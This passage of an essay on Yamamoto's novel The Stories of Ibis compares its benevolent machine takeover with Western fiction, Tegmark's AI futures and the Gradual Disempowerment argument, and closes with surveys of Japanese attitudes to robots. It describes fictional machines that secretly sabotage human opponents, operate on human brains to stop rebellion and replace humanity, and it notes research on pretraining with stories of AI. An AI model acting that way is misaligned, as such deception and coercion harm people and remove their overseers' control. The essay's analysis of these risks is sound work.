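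The main experiment used one simple setting, and AI companies may have better unpublished methods. Still, the result is a problem for anyone hoping that good stories will be enough, because a model can learn the moral of a story and still act against it.

### How much one story matters

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that stories like its *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI slipping out of human control, could cause the outcome they warn about. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" beside the rest of a model's training data. It adds that companies could leave out bad stories if they proved harmful, and that it would be good news if stories really had this power, because developers could supply a million about AIs behaving well.

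The argument about one story is convincing for a novel that is simply part of the pretraining text. *The Stories of Ibis* is perhaps 200,000 tokens long. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens of documents during the main part of pretraining, equal to some 25,000 such novels. The argument is less convincing when a company selects the stories and uses them late in training. Kutasov and colleagues reported a significant improvement from only 14 million tokens of fiction, or about 70 such novels. The AI Futures Project also allows for an exception, since a model might identify with a fictional AI if the story turned out to be eerily accurate.

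A developer looking for good examples might not choose Yamamoto's novel anyway. Ibis is kind, but alignment means acting on the values an AI's makers intend, and her civilisation no longer answers to its makers. One of Tice and colleagues' questions asks an AI how it would design its successor. The aligned answer is to follow the developers' specification, even if the AI's own preferences are lost. Ibis takes a man captive to enlighten him and won't tell him why, so she would probably not score well on such questions.

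## Comparison with Western takeover stories

The best-known Western stories of AI takeover are about wars. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and then hunts down the survivors. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won, and they keep most people unconscious in a simulated world while drawing energy from their bodies. The pattern goes back to the 1920 play *R.U.R.* by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which introduced the word "robot" and in which artificial workers slaughter most of humanity. War gives a writer a ready-made plot. Yamamoto does without a war plot by setting the takeover far in the past, and the suspense comes from what the storyteller will come to believe about it.

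Yamamoto's novel is closer to Western stories in which the machines mean well. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers secretly steer the world economy for humanity's good. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots protect people so thoroughly that people have no freedom left. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987 onward), people live in luxury under vastly superior machines called Minds.

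| Story | How machines gain power | Do humans know? | What humans may still choose | Does humanity continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* | Nuclear war | Yes | Whether to fight | Barely |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Humans give them the economy to run | They know of the machines, but not how far these control events | Their private lives, but not where society is going | Yes, in peace and plenty |
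| "With Folded Hands" | Contracts and bankruptcies | Yes, though surgery can remove the memory of resisting | Almost nothing | Yes, in idleness |
| The Culture novels | Long before the stories begin | Yes | Nearly everything in private life, but few large decisions | Yes, in huge numbers |
| *The Stories of Ibis* | Humans turn on them, then withdraw and dwindle | They know who is stronger, but have the history wrong | How to run their settlements, and even whether to raid the machines | It is dying out |

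### Asimov, Williamson and the duty to prevent harm

In "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, each of Earth's four regions has a supercomputer, called a Machine, that manages its economy. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices that the Machines are making small mistakes. The mistakes hurt members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who want to make economic decisions themselves. Byerley suspects the members of disobeying the Machines' instructions and wants to suppress the group. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have worked out that humanity needs them, so they are weakening their opponents, and they keep this secret because people would resent it.

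Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people have always been at the mercy of economic forces and the need to survive. Her answer is less comforting than she makes it sound, because those forces, unlike the Machines, can't single out the people who oppose them.

The motto of Williamson's robots, the humanoids, is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They offer people a lifetime of service in return for all their property. Stoddard (2006) points out in *Perfect Servants* that this takeover is peaceful and legal. When the main character refuses the offer, he goes bankrupt, and a bank that the humanoids now run seizes his business. The humanoids then forbid his wife to drive in the country or to cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces. If people find this frustrating, the humanoids operate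 on their brains to remove the urge to rebel.

Stoddard observes that Asimov and Williamson gave their robots nearly the same instructions. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to hurt people or to stand by while they come to harm. Stoddard connects the opposite results with American politics. Supporters of the New Deal saw government agencies as obedient servants of the public, while its opponents saw a protector that would end up running everything. *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* adds that Williamson looked at Asimov's helpful robot from another angle rather than going back to the old hostile one. Asimov's own takeover story appeared three years after Williamson's.

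In both Asimov's and Williamson's stories, the machines' duty to prevent harm causes most of the harm. Someone is always about to get hurt, so a powerful machine with this duty always has a reason to interfere. Calvin thinks the Machines have extended the First Law to cover humanity as a whole, which lets them hurt a few people for the sake of the rest. Yamamoto's machines follow the silver rule, which carries no such duty, so his settlers can live badly, steal and hate the machines without interference. His machines can also let humanity die out, which Williamson's humanoids would never do.

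The humanoids also take away novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. The first story Ibis tells is of this kind, about a player at risk of suicide. Ibis holds a man captive but lets him argue with what he hears, whereas the humanoids would have treated his arguments as a symptom.

### Life under the Culture's Minds

Banks's Culture is closer in mood to Yamamoto's world. Its citizens don't have to work, live for centuries, have glands that release drugs on demand, and generally like the Minds, who are openly in charge. They belong to several humanlike species and vastly outnumber the present population of Earth. Their society resembles the shared flourishing that Qi found in *The Stories of Ibis*, except that its human population isn't disappearing.

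Some readers nevertheless see the Culture as a dystopia. They find its citizens suspiciously alike. Among trillions of people with free goods and artificial wombs, they argue, somebody ought to be raising an army of clones or founding a dangerous cult. Since nobody does, they conclude that the Minds must be shaping people through propaganda or genetic design. They also doubt that intelligence makes the Minds kind, since other superintelligences in the books are not kind. In their view, the citizens are pampered pets, and anything that matters happens outside the Culture.

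Much of this case rests on what the novels leave out, but a novelist has to leave out most of a civilisation that size. *The Player of Games* (1988) provides firmer evidence. The Minds use a human game-player, Gurgeh, as their front to bring down a cruel empire. Ibis similarly picks a human storyteller to carry her tales to settlements that would never listen to an android, and she too keeps her purpose to herself at first.

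Defenders of the Culture say that anyone whose life depended on a game of chess would let a computer choose the moves. That makes sense for chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but people disagree about what a civilisation is for, and a computer's skill can't settle that for them. Yamamoto's settlers are far poorer than the Culture's citizens, but they still run their own villages by their own ideas, some of which are very mistaken.

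### Tegmark's scenarios

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) briefly defines each one for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Four of these futures overlap with the world of Yamamoto's novel.

The Benevolent Dictator scenario fits the novel worst. In that scenario "the AI runs society and enforces strict rules", and most people approve. Yamamoto's machines run their own society and largely leave the human one alone, and the settlers do not approve of them. Williamson's story matches the scenario more closely, but only because the humanoids operate on people who object.

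In Protector God, an almost all-powerful AI makes people as happy as it can while "intervening only in ways that preserve our feeling of control of our own destiny". It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Asimov's Machines are similar, although everyone knows they exist. The settlers in Yamamoto's novel feel in charge of their own lives, but they know the machines exist, and an AI devoted to human happiness would hardly leave people in scattered villages living partly on stolen supplies.

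Some Chinese critics charge that the novel's humans are captives, as in the Zookeeper scenario, where an AI "keeps some humans around, who feel treated like zoo animals". The settlers are certainly bitter, but about a war they think they lost, and only the storyteller seems to be held captive.

Descendants is the best match. In this scenario, "AIs replace humans, but give us a graceful exit", and people come to see the machines as worthy successors, much as parents are proud of a child who has learned from them and is cleverer than they are. Yamamoto's machines also replace humans gently, and the nurse who trains Shion is much like a parent. But the settlers aren't proud of the machines, because they think the machines killed their ancestors. Ibis's storytelling could be read as an attempt to inspire that pride.

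All four definitions depend partly on how people feel about their situation, so a machine could turn a Zookeeper world into a Descendants world just by changing people's minds. Ibis changes minds with stories and, if her last tale is accurate, with the truth, while the humanoids could do it with surgery. Both results would fall into the same category under Conn's definitions, so anyone who uses those definitions to judge a takeover also has to ask how its people came to be content.

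### Whether a gentle takeover is still a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe even if no machine ever attacked anyone. Societies serve people reasonably well today, it argues, partly because people vote and decide what to buy, and partly because economies and governments have always needed human workers. In the United States, wages equal about 60 per cent of economic output and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

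If AI did the work, most of that money would stop going to workers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that insisted on human decisions would lose out to rivals that didn't. People might use politics to protect themselves, but the companies gaining from AI would also use their wealth to influence it. None of this requires power-seeking machines, and Kulveit and colleagues do not think making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would be enough to stop it.

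At worst, machines would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. In the milder version, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but most economic activity no longer involves them. Kulveit and colleagues call even this "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals.

By this standard, Yamamoto's settlers have lost nearly everything. The machine cities don't need their work, and the settlers take what they want from the machines because they apparently have little to trade. Even their culture is starting to come from androids. Kulveit and colleagues include artistic creation and companionship among the roles where machines could displace people, and Ibis takes on both when she reads to a wounded storyteller.

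The machines' goodwill protects the settlers from the worst version of a takeover for as long as it lasts, but it does nothing about the lost potential. The disagreement is over whether people running their own affairs matters in itself, or mainly because nobody else can be trusted to look after them. Someone who takes the second view could accept Ibis's world if they trusted her, but no amount of kindness on her part would make it acceptable to someone who takes the first.

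Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička objects that they let technology drive events and consider only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster with no serious opposition. In practice, people organise against new technologies and act on their beliefs about them, true or false. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly think it is failing. Jedlička also expects some people to grow attached to AI and others to resist it because they feel pushed.

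Yamamoto's future history has plenty of conflict of this kind. Humans killed AIs and shut themselves away, and many generations later their descendants are still robbing supply trucks because of a legend. In this respect it is more believable than a smooth decline. But the novel offers little hope to anyone counting on resistance, because people do resist and the machines inherit the world anyway. Jedlička's objections also concern how likely the gradual scenario is. If it happened, it would be just as bad as Kulveit and colleagues think.

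### How Japanese the optimism is

One possible explanation for the novel's friendly machines is its Japanese origin. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* draws the usual contrast between Hollywood's robots, who are humanity's natural enemies, and Japan's, who are its companions. It traces the Western attitude to a habit of dividing the world into conquerors and conquered, and the Japanese attitude to Shinto, Japan's native religion, in which spirits can live in rocks and tools. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* also suggests that slave-owning societies learned to fear being overthrown by the people they oppressed, and that this fear may be "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian".

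*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) gives several more possible reasons. Buddhism teaches that nothing has a fixed self, which makes the line between people and machines less important, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori has proposed that robots could realise their Buddha-nature. Japanese companies that brought in robots tended to retrain their workers instead of dismissing them. From 1951, Japanese readers also had Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics. His maker builds him to replace a son and then rejects him. Yamamoto's account of humans turning on the machines they made is somewhat similar.

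However, when MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, they found much less difference than these explanations would predict. They used an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link two ideas and may reveal attitudes they would not admit to. Both groups associated pleasant things more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but this apparently had not made them like robots any more.

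MacDorman and colleagues also describe a six-country questionnaire study by Bartneck and others. Americans were the most positive about dealing with robots, while Japanese participants worried about robots' effect on society and about the emotional side of dealing with them. The participants came from groups with special interests, such as online robot forums, and university staff are hardly typical either, so neither result shows what the whole population thinks. Both still count against the idea that Japan is unusually fond of robots.

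Recent surveys of the general public suggest something closer to indifference. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) calls Japanese opinion "strikingly pessimistic" compared with that of other Asian countries. Its main figures, reprinted in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, come from a 2024 Ipsos survey that included about 1,000 Japanese respondents. The foundation suggests that a gloomy economic outlook, distrust of institutions and unfamiliarity with AI may explain the pessimism. Only about 19 per cent of Japanese employees used AI at work, against 30 to 55 per cent in the other countries with similar data.

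Yet Japan was also among the six least worried countries in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, as The National (2025) reported. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34 per cent of adults across the survey's 25 countries were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States. The two findings are compatible if many Japanese people expect little good from AI and aren't especially afraid of it. Ipsos (2026) found this pattern in its newest survey, with Japan lower on both excitement and nervousness. None of these surveys covered androids inheriting the Earth, and opinions in the 2020s are weak evidence of what a novelist was thinking in 2006.

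Western fiction doesn't always portray machines as hostile, either. Stoddard says that Asimov's ideal servant almost entirely replaced the murderous robot in science fiction, and Banks wrote a series about kindly machine rulers. Even *R.U.R.* ends with two robots who learn love and compassion and can have children. This ending connects robots with love, much as Yamamoto's Japanese title does through its pun on "AI" and "love".

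The East-West contrast is partly a Western invention. In *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, Schneider and Yu (2025) discuss *The Creator* (2023), a British director's film about a war between a technophobic West and an AI-friendly East. They place it in a long tradition of Western fantasies about high-tech Asia, and argue that people in Asia imagine AI in many ways. Gray (2026) heard people in Japanese robotics refer to Shinto, Buddhism and friendly robot characters, but treats these references as ways particular communities explain their work, not as evidence of a single Japanese worldview.

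Some of the tradition is also more recent than it appears. Šabanović (2014) writes in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that popular Japanese images of the 1930s showed threatening robots arriving from abroad. The mechanical dolls of the Edo period, which Japanese roboticists now present as the ancestors of their machines, had fallen into relative obscurity until their revival in the 1960s. Government, industry and universities have since worked to make robots seem traditional and welcome.

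That campaign was at a high point just before Yamamoto's novel came out. The 2005 World Expo in Aichi had about a hundred robots cleaning, giving directions and looking after children, in line with a government plan to make "partner robots" a major industry. The robot seal PARO, which care homes use to comfort elderly people, went on sale in Japan the same year. In 2006 Yamamoto published "The Day Shion Came", in which a robot learns to care for the elderly. He may or may not have had the Expo in mind, but Japanese readers had recently heard a great deal about robots like Shion from people who wanted to sell them.
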